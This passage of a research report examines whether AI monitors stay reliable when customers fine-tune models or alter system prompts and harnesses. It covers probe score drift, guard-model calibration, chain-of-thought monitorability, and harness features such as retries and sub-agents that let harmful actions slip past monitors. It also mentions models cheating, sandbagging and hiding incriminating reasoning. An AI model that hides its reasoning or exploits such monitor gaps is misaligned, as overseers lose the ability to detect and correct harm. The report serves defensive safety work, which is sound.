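| Original model, 2.33 | 1% | 1,000 | 75% |
| Fine-tuned model, 2.33 | 3.4% | 3,400 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, 2.83 | 1% | 1,000 | 37% |
| Fine-tuned model, 1.83 | 9.2% | 9,200 | 75% |

With the old threshold, reviewers get more than three times as many false alarms and the monitor still misses more harm. At two minutes per alert, the extra 2,400 alerts would take 80 hours of work a day. If the reviewers can only get through 1,000 alerts and choose them at random, they will find about 17% of the harmful actions. If they instead review the 1,000 with the highest scores, which is equivalent to raising the threshold to 2.83, they will find 37%.

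### Lost ranking and shifted scores

Moving the threshold can't fully repair this monitor, because harmful and harmless scores now overlap more. The usual measure of how well a monitor separates them is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For two normal distributions with the same spread, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the formula

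**AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)**

where *d* is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fine-tuning reduced *d* from 3 to 2, so the AUC fell from 0.983 to 0.921. That looks like a small loss, but it halves the detection rate at 1% false positives.

A change of scale has the opposite pattern. If fine-tuning had halved every score, the order of the scores would be the same, so the AUC would still be 0.983. But with the threshold still at 2.33, the monitor would detect only 5% of harmful actions and raise almost no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 1.16 would restore the original 1% false alarm rate and 75% detection rate. A provider that checked only the AUC would miss this failure, and one that only counted alerts might think the monitor had improved.

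Real scores don't follow bell curves, which makes the AUC an even less reliable guide to detection. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor with an AUC of 0.957 on one benchmark detected 64.2% of cases when false alarms were limited to 5%. On another, the AUC was lower (0.935) but detection was higher (71.9%).

### Guard models and unfamiliar writers

None of the closest studies tested models that a provider's customers had fine-tuned. Some evidence comes from guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe for content moderation. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models. Their tests included answers that ten different models gave to adversarial prompts.

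They measured calibration, which is how well a guard model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, it should get about 90 of them right. If it gets only 60 right, the error for that group is 30 points. The calibration error averages these gaps over all confidence levels. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flagged answers that are harmful.

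| Guard model | Source of the answers it trained on | F1 across the ten models | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | Internal Llama versions | 44.4–74.6% | 10.5–49.4% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Mistral | 31.2–89.3% | 22.2–40.8% |
| WildGuard | A more diverse set of models | 80.0–94.5% | 9.2–37.3% |

Llama-Guard's calibration error was lowest on answers from Llama 2, which is related to the models whose answers it was trained on, and highest on answers from Solar. If the same confidence score is more reliable for some models' answers than for others, a single threshold will produce different error rates across models. Training a monitor on answers from many models seems to improve F1 but doesn't remove the problem.

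Liu and colleagues split an existing collection of answers by model, so the groups may have contained different shares of harmful answers, which would affect F1 even if the guard model worked equally well on all of them. The ten models also differ from one another more than a customer's fine-tuned model is likely to differ from its original. The study is good evidence that a monitor's performance can depend on which model wrote the text, but it is a poor basis for estimating the effect of one fine-tuning job.

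### Probes on a model's activations

Other monitors use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds the results to produce a score. Probes take much less compute to run than a second language model, but each depends on the internals of one particular model. If fine-tuning shifts all the activations in the same way, every score moves by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. If it changes harmful and harmless cases differently, the probe may no longer distinguish them.

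Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, then left the probes unchanged while altering the models. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. The figure was 54% when the adapter was trained on a compressed model. In about 14% of cases, the AUC fell below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe. Compression alone rarely caused a large drop and never made a probe unusable. The damage also depended on what the probe was looking for:

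| What the probe detects | Cases with a large AUC drop | Median change in detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −11.7 points |
| Requests the model should refuse | 8% | −3.3 points |

These figures include the compressed models, so the figures for fine-tuning alone would probably be worse. The first row is a concern for the insurer, whose claims letters are full of names, addresses and medical details. Duan suggests that personal information may be a finer detail in the activations than broad harmfulness, so fine-tuning may displace it more easily.

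Duan's results mostly concern ranking. Shire and Kim (2026) tested a fixed threshold in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the model with a later version and measured the false-positive rate again. It at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, stayed within a factor of two in seven, and fell by more than half in one. The AUC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058.

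The worst case for false alarms came when an instruction-following version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, raising the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. Detection also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, because harmful prompts scored higher too. The extra false alarms would overwhelm reviewers but would not directly let more harm through. A later Mistral update cut detection from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUC was almost unchanged at 0.973, and the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous value, so a provider could easily have mistaken the change for an improvement.

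The two studies' results differ on how much ranking worsens, perhaps partly because of their probes. Duan trained each probe on at most about 600 examples and tested six layers of each model, whereas Shire and Kim used 3,200 examples and chose the best layer. A provider with well-trained probes may therefore have more trouble with its thresholds than with ranking.

Most of the updates Shire and Kim tested were developers' own releases, which can change a model far more than a customer would. They also trained adapters themselves, which is closer to what a customer does. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the monitor's false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it was 21 times its target. This is a problem for providers because adding safety examples is the simplest way to protect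 a model's refusals during fine-tuning. Mixing in 5% safety data may shift the scores much less than training only on safety data, but the provider should check the monitor afterward.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added small amounts of noise to the internal representations that a toxicity classifier reads. Its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, the level of guessing, but its average confidence fell by only 14%. The researchers acknowledge that real updates may change a model differently from artificial noise. Duan's real fine-tunes lowered the AUC by a median of 0.04 to 0.06, so a complete collapse is unlikely to be typical. Even so, the result means a provider can't rely on a drop in confidence to reveal that a classifier is failing.

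### Recalibrating for each customer

To recalibrate the monitor, the provider sets its threshold again using the customer's fine-tuned model. If the monitor is a probe that reads prompts, the provider can run its stored prompts through that model. If the monitor reads actions, the provider can't reuse actions stored from the original model, because the fine-tuned model would have written different ones. The provider has to generate new actions or collect them from the customer's use, and zero data retention may make collecting them impossible.

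The examples should also come from the customer's own type of work. Tsatsos set a threshold at which probes caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one dataset, but with the same model and threshold, they caught only 19–34% of toxic prompts in another. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A threshold set on programming tasks could therefore fail in an office that handles arson and injury claims, even without fine-tuning.

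Setting a threshold for a low false-positive rate takes many harmless examples. With 1,000, the threshold for a 1% rate depends on roughly the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8–1.2%. Published tests often have far fewer. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) set its thresholds on 51 harmless examples, so a single false alarm makes the rate 2%. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, 23 harmless examples were too few to establish even a 10% limit.

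Reviewers only need to label the highest-scoring of the 10,000 actions, since only those affect the threshold. The provider can have people check the top 200, remove any harmful ones and set the threshold using all the actions that remain. The provider should select and check the actions itself, because a customer could be careless or dishonest about which ones were harmless.

Skipping the check because nearly all traffic is harmless could hide the harm that fine-tuning caused. Suppose 2% of the fine-tuned model's actions in the invented example are harmful. A provider that assumed all the actions were harmless and set the threshold to flag the top 1% would put it at about 3.1 and detect 27% of the harmful actions, instead of 37%. Shire and Kim found a similar problem when they carried a threshold over by its rank in live traffic. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of the traffic between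 measurements, the new threshold caught only 20.5–32% of the harmful prompts.

Resetting the threshold works well for false alarms when done properly. In nine comparisons, Shire and Kim reset it on stored harmless prompts and brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target, so a target of 1% became at most 1.02%. The detection rate mostly stayed close to its earlier level or rose. In the Mistral case with very many false alarms, it ended at 35.1%, below the original 39.6%.

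If the monitor has become worse at ranking harmful outputs above harmless ones, the provider has to repair the monitor itself. Duan retrained probes on the updated models and typically recovered about 98% of the lost AUC, but retraining requires labelled harmful and harmless examples. Another repair needs only unlabelled prompts, which are run through both the original and updated models to learn how to translate the new activations back into the form the probe expects. Duan tried this on 111 probes, and it repaired all of them, judged by AUC. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of it, the false-positive rate was often still off target by a factor of more than 1.5, so the provider would still have to reset the threshold.

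Temperature scaling is a simpler adjustment for guard models. It can correct overconfidence by making all confidence scores more or less extreme, but it doesn't change their ranking. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it reduced Llama-Guard's average calibration error on answers from 22.7% to 19.4%, but raised the error of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard model for answers, from 11.4% to 14.5%. They chose the setting on one dataset and applied it to the others, which is much like giving every customer the same correction.

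A customer may also disagree with the provider about what is harmful, and then the monitor needs more than a new threshold. *Regime-Conditional Verification* by Sandoval and Topcu (2026) describes an add-on that learns where a safety classifier is likely to depart from a deployer's policy and corrects those decisions. At best, it caught 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed. The add-on could suit the insurer's rules on payments and records if there are enough labelled examples to show what those rules mean.

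Recalibration also goes out of date, for example if the customer fine-tunes again or a storm changes the letters coming in. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier can drop from 95% to 80% accuracy without any error signal if nobody labels its decisions. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample and raised an alarm if the distributions differed too much. This detected about 87% of the changes Leong introduced. But on mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms about drift became 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the detector on representative traffic.

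The changes in Leong's tests were also large, mostly replacing harmless prompts with harmful ones. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on toxic comments, warns that a particular type of abuse can increase while the overall text changes only modestly. If a fine-tuned model started mishandling only flood claims, the insurer's overall scores might look normal.

### Too few harmful examples

The false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure again, because a working deployment produces harmless actions all day. Measuring the detection rate requires harmful actions, which should be rare. If *N* is the number of actions that reviewers label at random, ε the share that are harmful and *R* the true detection rate, *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) gives the variance of the estimate as

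**Var ≈ *R*(1 − *R*) / (*N*ε)**

The denominator is the expected number of harmful actions in the sample. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) likewise ties the precision of a measured detection rate to the number of harmful examples, regardless of the number of harmless ones. To measure a detection rate of 57% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the provider needs about 377 harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label about 3.8 million actions to find that many. If one in a million is harmful, a model that takes 100,000 actions a day would need about ten years to produce them.

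A small sample can miss even a large decline in the monitor's detection rate. If the monitor catches 15 of 20 harmful actions, the measured rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. The true rate could still be the original 75%, or it could have fallen to 57%.

Looking only at alerts doesn't help, because nobody reviews the harmful actions that the monitor misses. Suppose the invented example also includes ten harmful actions a day. Before fine-tuning, reviewers see about 1,000 false alarms and seven or eight real ones. After the provider raises the threshold to 2.83, they still see about 1,000 false alarms, but only about four real ones. They can't tell whether the monitor has got worse or the model is taking fewer harmful actions.

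The provider can avoid the wait by having a red team use the fine-tuned model to produce attacks in a sandbox. These attacks have to use the fine-tuned model's style and tools, because replaying the original model's attacks would measure the old detection rate again. They may still differ from what a misaligned model would do on its own, but the original evaluation had the same weakness.

At ten minutes per attempt, 377 attempts would take about 63 hours, which is practical for one large customer. Repeating this for 500 customers would take more than 31,000 hours. A provider could reset the threshold for every customer but run the full red-team test only on the models that can do the most damage. For the rest, it could test one model from each group of similar fine-tuning jobs, but the detection rate would be an estimate for the group rather than a measurement of each customer's model.

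## Whether a fine-tuned model's written reasoning can still be monitored

A monitor has more evidence if it can read the model's chain of thought as well as its actions. Suppose the insurer's model writes a letter refusing a valid flood claim and cites a real clause of the policy. The letter looks like any other refusal, but a monitor could flag it if the model had written in its reasoning that the damage was covered and that refusing would close the claim faster. Fine-tuning can remove this evidence by making the reasoning shorter, vaguer or less predictive of what the model does.

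*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons why reading a model's reasoning can work. First, models built on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, must write down some of their reasoning when a task takes a long series of dependent steps. Information passes upward through a fixed number of layers for each token, and the model can carry a result back to the lower layers only by writing it down. Second, models often reason in writing even when they don't need to, and researchers have found phrases as plain as "Let's hack" in the reasoning of models that cheated.

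Monitoring is more reliable when the model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, but only difficult tasks require this. A long attack on the insurer's records system probably would, whereas wrongly refusing one claim would not. To catch wrongful refusals, the insurer would rely mostly on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning, which fine-tuning changes most easily. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on hard tasks, the text could contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

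### Faithful reasoning and informative reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Monitorability is a more practical standard, met when a monitor can predict a particular aspect of the model's behavior from the text. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, illustrate the difference with a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The missing step means the reasoning isn't completely faithful, but a monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow it.

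Monitoring fails if the relevant information is missing or in a form the monitor can't understand. Guan and colleagues therefore care about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability. They consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure.

OpenAI introduced its monitorability tests in December 2025 in the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. In these tests, a second model reads what the tested model wrote and answers a question about the tested model's behavior. The researchers then check that answer against the known truth.

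| Type of test | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a planted hint changed the model's answer |
| Process | Which steps the model took to solve a problem |
| Outcome property | Whether the result has some property, such as cheating on a programming task |

The score is called g-mean². In its simplest form it is

**g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate**

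A monitor that catches 90% of the cases it should catch and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Intervention tests need a correction because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. If a hint raises the share of runs with that answer from 20% to 60%, only two-thirds of the hinted answers are due to the hint.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the December paper found that monitorability generally improves as models reason longer. Monitors that could read the reasoning also did substantially better than those limited to actions and final answers.

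The paper also seemed to show that monitorability fell late in one reinforcement learning run, on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. The model had almost stopped responding to the test's hints, so most of the apparent effects were chance variation. OpenAI now uses 60% of the samples for each problem to decide whether the hint had a real effect, and computes the score from the rest. A provider that tested a fine-tuned model without this precaution could report a decline that hadn't happened.

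### Training on answers without reasoning

Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile because it may depend on how developers train models today. They list four threats to it: much more reinforcement learning, direct supervision of the reasoning, indirect pressure from rewards on other outputs, and new architectures. A customer can't change the architecture of a provider's model, but reinforcement fine-tuning can introduce the other three on a small scale. Supervised fine-tuning adds a simpler risk, since customers' examples usually contain answers and no reasoning.

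To test this, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, reading comprehension or school maths. Only the maths examples included worked steps. The researchers then asked the models to reason step by step and applied three tests adapted from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023): cutting the reasoning off partway, replacing later steps with filler, and paraphrasing them. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is gone, the missing half probably had little effect on it. If a paraphrase changes the answer, the model was responding to the wording more than the logic.

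Llama's reasoning generally became less faithful after training on the medical or comprehension answers, whether the low-rank adapters had rank 8, 16 or 32. When one fine-tuned version was asked to diagnose an eye condition, its reasoning steps kept repeating that the patient had pain and blurry vision and needed immediate attention, which would give a monitor almost no information.

Fine-tuning had minimal effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is only limited reassurance, because many of GPT-4's reasoning steps seemed to have little influence on its answers even before fine-tuning.

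None of these was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to reason at length before it answers. The study is therefore a dated guide to current flagship models, but OpenAI's remaining supervised fine-tuning customers are also training models of this older type. The insurer's 20,000 letters would teach its model to answer claims without writing out its reasoning first, so a monitor would see only the letter and the database command. Staff could add written reasons to the examples, but the model would then learn how claims handlers justify decisions, which may differ from how it makes its own.

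Some customers might instead train on reasoning copied from another model. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* warns that OpenAI's models may inherit unmonitorable reasoning from earlier models this way, and the same could happen to a customer's model.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement fine-tuning strengthens the chain of thought behind high-scoring answers, so it matters whether the customer's grader can read that reasoning. On OpenAI's platform, it apparently can't. OpenAI's *Graders* lists the model's output text, a structured version of it, any tool calls, the response choices and audio as the grader's inputs from the model. The guide lists no field for reasoning, although it doesn't state outright that OpenAI withholds it. Microsoft also requires a grader for reinforcement fine-tuning on Azure, where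 o4-mini is listed as generally available and GPT-5 as a private preview.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader partly protects monitorability, because the grader can't penalize the model for what the reasoning reveals. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a reward for one can change the other. For example, if the insurer rewarded confident letters, the model might also stop mentioning doubts in its reasoning. Redwood Research says researchers have already observed this kind of spillover.

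The evidence is mixed on how much rewarding a model for task results harms monitoring of its written reasoning. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that rewarding outcomes made reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that reasoning could become less informative about the output when the reward covered only the task.

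Customers can also expose a model's reasoning to the grader by asking for an explanation in the answer. If the insurer's model had to include a paragraph of reasons in its letter and the grader scored that paragraph, the model would learn to write reasons that score well. A monitor should therefore treat the paragraph like the rest of the letter and give it less weight than reasoning the grader never saw.

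### Rewards that reach the reasoning

A customer who trains an open-weight model can let a grader read everything the model writes, including its reasoning. Research on concealed reasoning, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, has found that some models can keep incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning when training or instructions encourage this.

Rewarding a model's reasoning doesn't always make it less useful to a monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* also tried a reward for reasoning that carries more information about the output, which kept the monitor's accuracy high in all three test environments. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) proposes fine-tuning on correct answers with an added incentive for steps that follow predictably from earlier ones. But in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning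 in Large Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning that made reasoning more faithful on one set of questions also cut the model's accuracy by about 20%.

Customers are more likely to reward brevity, because long reasoning is slow and expensive. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank adapters for three open-weight reasoning models on 2,223 competition maths problems. They compared a fixed length limit, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem.

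To measure faithfulness, they showed other models a question and the trained model's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a similar question. They did this with and without the chain of thought and calculated the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

**Gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)**

If reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 33%. It fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training setting, but in one case it rose:

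| Model | Training method | Cut in reasoning length | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Target length | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Shorter than other answers | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Shorter than other answers | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the losses came from models answering less consistently. On a diabetes task, the original Olmo3 answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. One trained version answered yes in about half the samples for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. It still gave glucose as the main factor in its reasoning, but the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. An insurance model with this problem could cite the storm date as the deciding factor in every claim, yet approve or deny similar claims almost at random.

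Monitorability held up better. When information about a user's views influenced the answer, no trained model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08. On medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a sentence saying most colleagues favour a wrong answer, the drop was usually 0.1 or less. But with the tightest length target, g-mean² fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The monitor classified 40% of Qwen3-8B's responses as ignoring the cue, up from 6%. Sometimes the shortened reasoning omitted the cue and gave medical reasons for the same answer.

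The loss depended on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning compared with its original length. Olmo3 wrote more under the tightest target than Qwen3-8B did under the fixed limit, yet Olmo3 scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A provider therefore can't set one minimum length for every customer. The study tested small models answering questions, so it doesn't establish what training for brevity does to an agent with tools.

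### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability can also fall without any customer training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, lists reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. In the system card's tests without pressure to evade the monitor, Astra scored lower on monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning.

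Most of the gap came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence, and Astra more often wrote little or nothing. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer, but it remained on two tests. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while its written reasoning gave an explanation that seemed independent of that opinion. OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without reasoning in writing. This weakens the argument from necessity, since a model that relies less on written reasoning can do more without a monitor seeing it.

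A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers mentioned the planted hints more often. But a monitor with access to everything, the type OpenAI uses in production, generally did worse on Astra.

The architecture of later models may also make their reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers, which reuse the same layers and so allow more computation between written tokens, alarmed several safety experts. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They didn't necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

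OpenAI released Astra anyway because the company's tests suggested that the model was better aligned. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. A monitor raised these flags, so some of the drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor. In any case, a control evaluation can't count a model's good behaviour as a safeguard.

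For fine-tuning, Astra's decline means that a customer's model may start from a lower score if the provider builds it on a newer model.

### A before-and-after test

Before approving a fine-tuned model, a provider that relies on reading the reasoning could run it and the original model on the same tasks with the same monitor, resetting the monitor's threshold for the fine-tuned model. Some tasks should come from OpenAI's published tests and others from the customer's work. For the insurer, the provider could add a note to some letters saying that a manager wants the claim refused, then check whether the monitor detects when the note changed the decision.

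The monitor should judge each run from the reasoning alone, the actions alone, and both together, so that the provider can see what the reasoning adds. The original and fine-tuned models should both use the reasoning setting the customer will use. If the provider compared only texts of equal length, it could miss the most likely damage, which is that the fine-tuned model writes less. The provider should also count empty chains of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy additional check, in which a language model scores the reasoning for legibility and for how completely it covers the steps to the answer.

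Small samples limit this test too. If the monitor caught 85% of 200 influenced decisions from the original model and 75% of 200 from the fine-tuned model, the true drop could be from about 2 to 18 percentage points.

During reinforcement learning for several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI accidentally gave some graders access to the chain of thought, against company policy. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research largely agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models.

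Redwood was still worried about rare statements. A model might mention a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, receive a lower reward each time, and learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. A before-and-after test would probably miss this, because even the original model would have a 37% chance of never mentioning the goal in 1,000 runs. Redwood thinks monitoring would probably still catch such a model when it attempted something harmful, so losing these statements would matter more for learning about the model's goals than for control.

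Legibility and coverage scores can miss a different failure, an explanation that omits the real cause of an answer. The shortened medical reasoning that left out the cue and argued for the same answer could score well on both, because it was clear and seemed complete. Only a test with a planted cue would reveal the omission.

The test also can't rule out harm that requires no written reasoning. The insurer's model could delete a year of claims with one command, without writing any reasoning first. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can flag many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. A wrongly refused claim is harder to catch this way, because the letter alone may not show whether the model refused it on purpose or by mistake.

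## How system prompts and custom harnesses change the tested environment

The argument that worst-case testing already covers a customer's model holds only in the tested environment. A customer can change that environment by using a different system prompt or harness, without altering the model's weights.

A harness can be a large program. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, counted 844,530 lines of code in Grok Build, a coding harness published by xAI. Grok Build has one system prompt for the main agent and another for sub-agents, which work on parts of a task. The insurer's harness would be far smaller, but its developers have to make many of the same choices.

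### The parts of a harness

Each part of a harness can break an assumption behind an evaluation:

| Part | What an evaluation may assume | A customer's choice that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model can edit files and run tests | The insurer adds a tool that pays claims |
| Permissions | The tools reach only a copy of the data | The tools work on the live database |
| Memory | Each run starts blank | The harness saves notes, so a false statement in one letter can affect later claims |
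| Context management | The model sees its instructions and every earlier step | The harness shortens old messages and drops an instruction |
| Retries | A blocked action ends the attempt | The harness treats the block as an error and tries again |
| Sub-agents | One monitor reads the whole task | Ten sub-agents work in separate conversations |
| Approval steps | A person reads each risky request | Requests go through if nobody answers within five minutes |
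| Network access | The sandbox has no internet connection | The server can reach the internet and the insurer's other systems |

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so its context has to be managed. One method is compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. Suppose a manager tells the agent on Monday to hold all payments on a suspicious policy. If Tuesday's summary omits that instruction, the model no longer has it in context and may pay a claim on the policy without deliberately disobeying.

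Retries can let more harmful actions through even when the monitor works exactly as it did in the test. If the monitor catches 95% of harmful attempts and a block ends the task, the model has a 5% chance of success. If the harness allows five tries, the chance that at least one gets through rises to 23%, assuming the tries are independent. The developer may have added the retries for an unrelated reason, such as coping with a slow database.

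When a harness splits work among sub-agents, a monitor that scores each conversation separately may lack the context to recognise harm. For example, one sub-agent might change a claimant's bank details and another might approve a payment. Both steps are routine in a claims office, so the monitor can't detect that together they send money to the wrong person. Whether the provider could connect the conversations depends on which of the harness's logs it receives.

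### How much a harness adds to capability

Customers usually choose a harness to make the model more useful, and the gain can be very large. The clearest measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which is behind the games, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations.

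| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score in the adapter with no reasoning effort was 34 points higher than its best score in the standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On the games that Astra solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

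OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the increase to retaining reasoning and turning on compaction. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings on. Customers can make this kind of change without training the model.

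It is easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. With the same harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. A provider could make the same mistake by comparing a customer's model in a good harness with a red-team model in a poor one. It could also fail to notice that its red team had been using a poor harness. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, for example, used simple harnesses.

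These games probably reward context management more than most work does, since a player who forgets a rule has to rediscover it. The result therefore doesn't mean that a better harness would make an attack on the insurer's records 50% more likely to succeed. But long attacks also require a model to keep track of what it has tried, so a provider should give its red team at least the context management it sells to customers.

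ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run code. Astra wrote programs to read the game board, search for moves and plan ahead, and for longer games it built small software libraries. If a customer installs a tool that lets the model write more tools, as the insurer's shell could, a list of the installed tools doesn't show everything the model can use.

### What happens to safety scores

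A harness can also change how safely a model answers, though less consistently. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six models the same questions directly and through three simple harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance.

In the ReAct harness, the model could alternate between reasoning and using a calculator, a text search or a scratchpad. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first copy could revise it once. The map-reduce harness split each question into smaller ones, had the model answer them separately, and combined the answers. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the model refused the right requests.

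| Model | Safe answers, asked directly | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

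The last three columns give the change in percentage points. Across all models, ReAct and the multi-agent harness each lowered the rate of safe answers by only 0.8 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Much of that drop may come from how the test worked. Three of the four question sets were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. The model then answered open questions, and the last step had to match the results to options missing from the earlier steps. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching to open questions alone raised the share of safe answers on sycophancy from 33.7% to 53.3%. Part of that increase comes from scoring, because another model judged the open answers while a program marked the multiple-choice ones.

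The 7.3 points are therefore evidence that a harness can lose information without anyone noticing, and only weak evidence that splitting tasks makes models behave worse. If the insurer's harness split a claim into "check the policy", "estimate the damage" and "settle the claim", the £2,000 limit could go missing the same way the answer options did.

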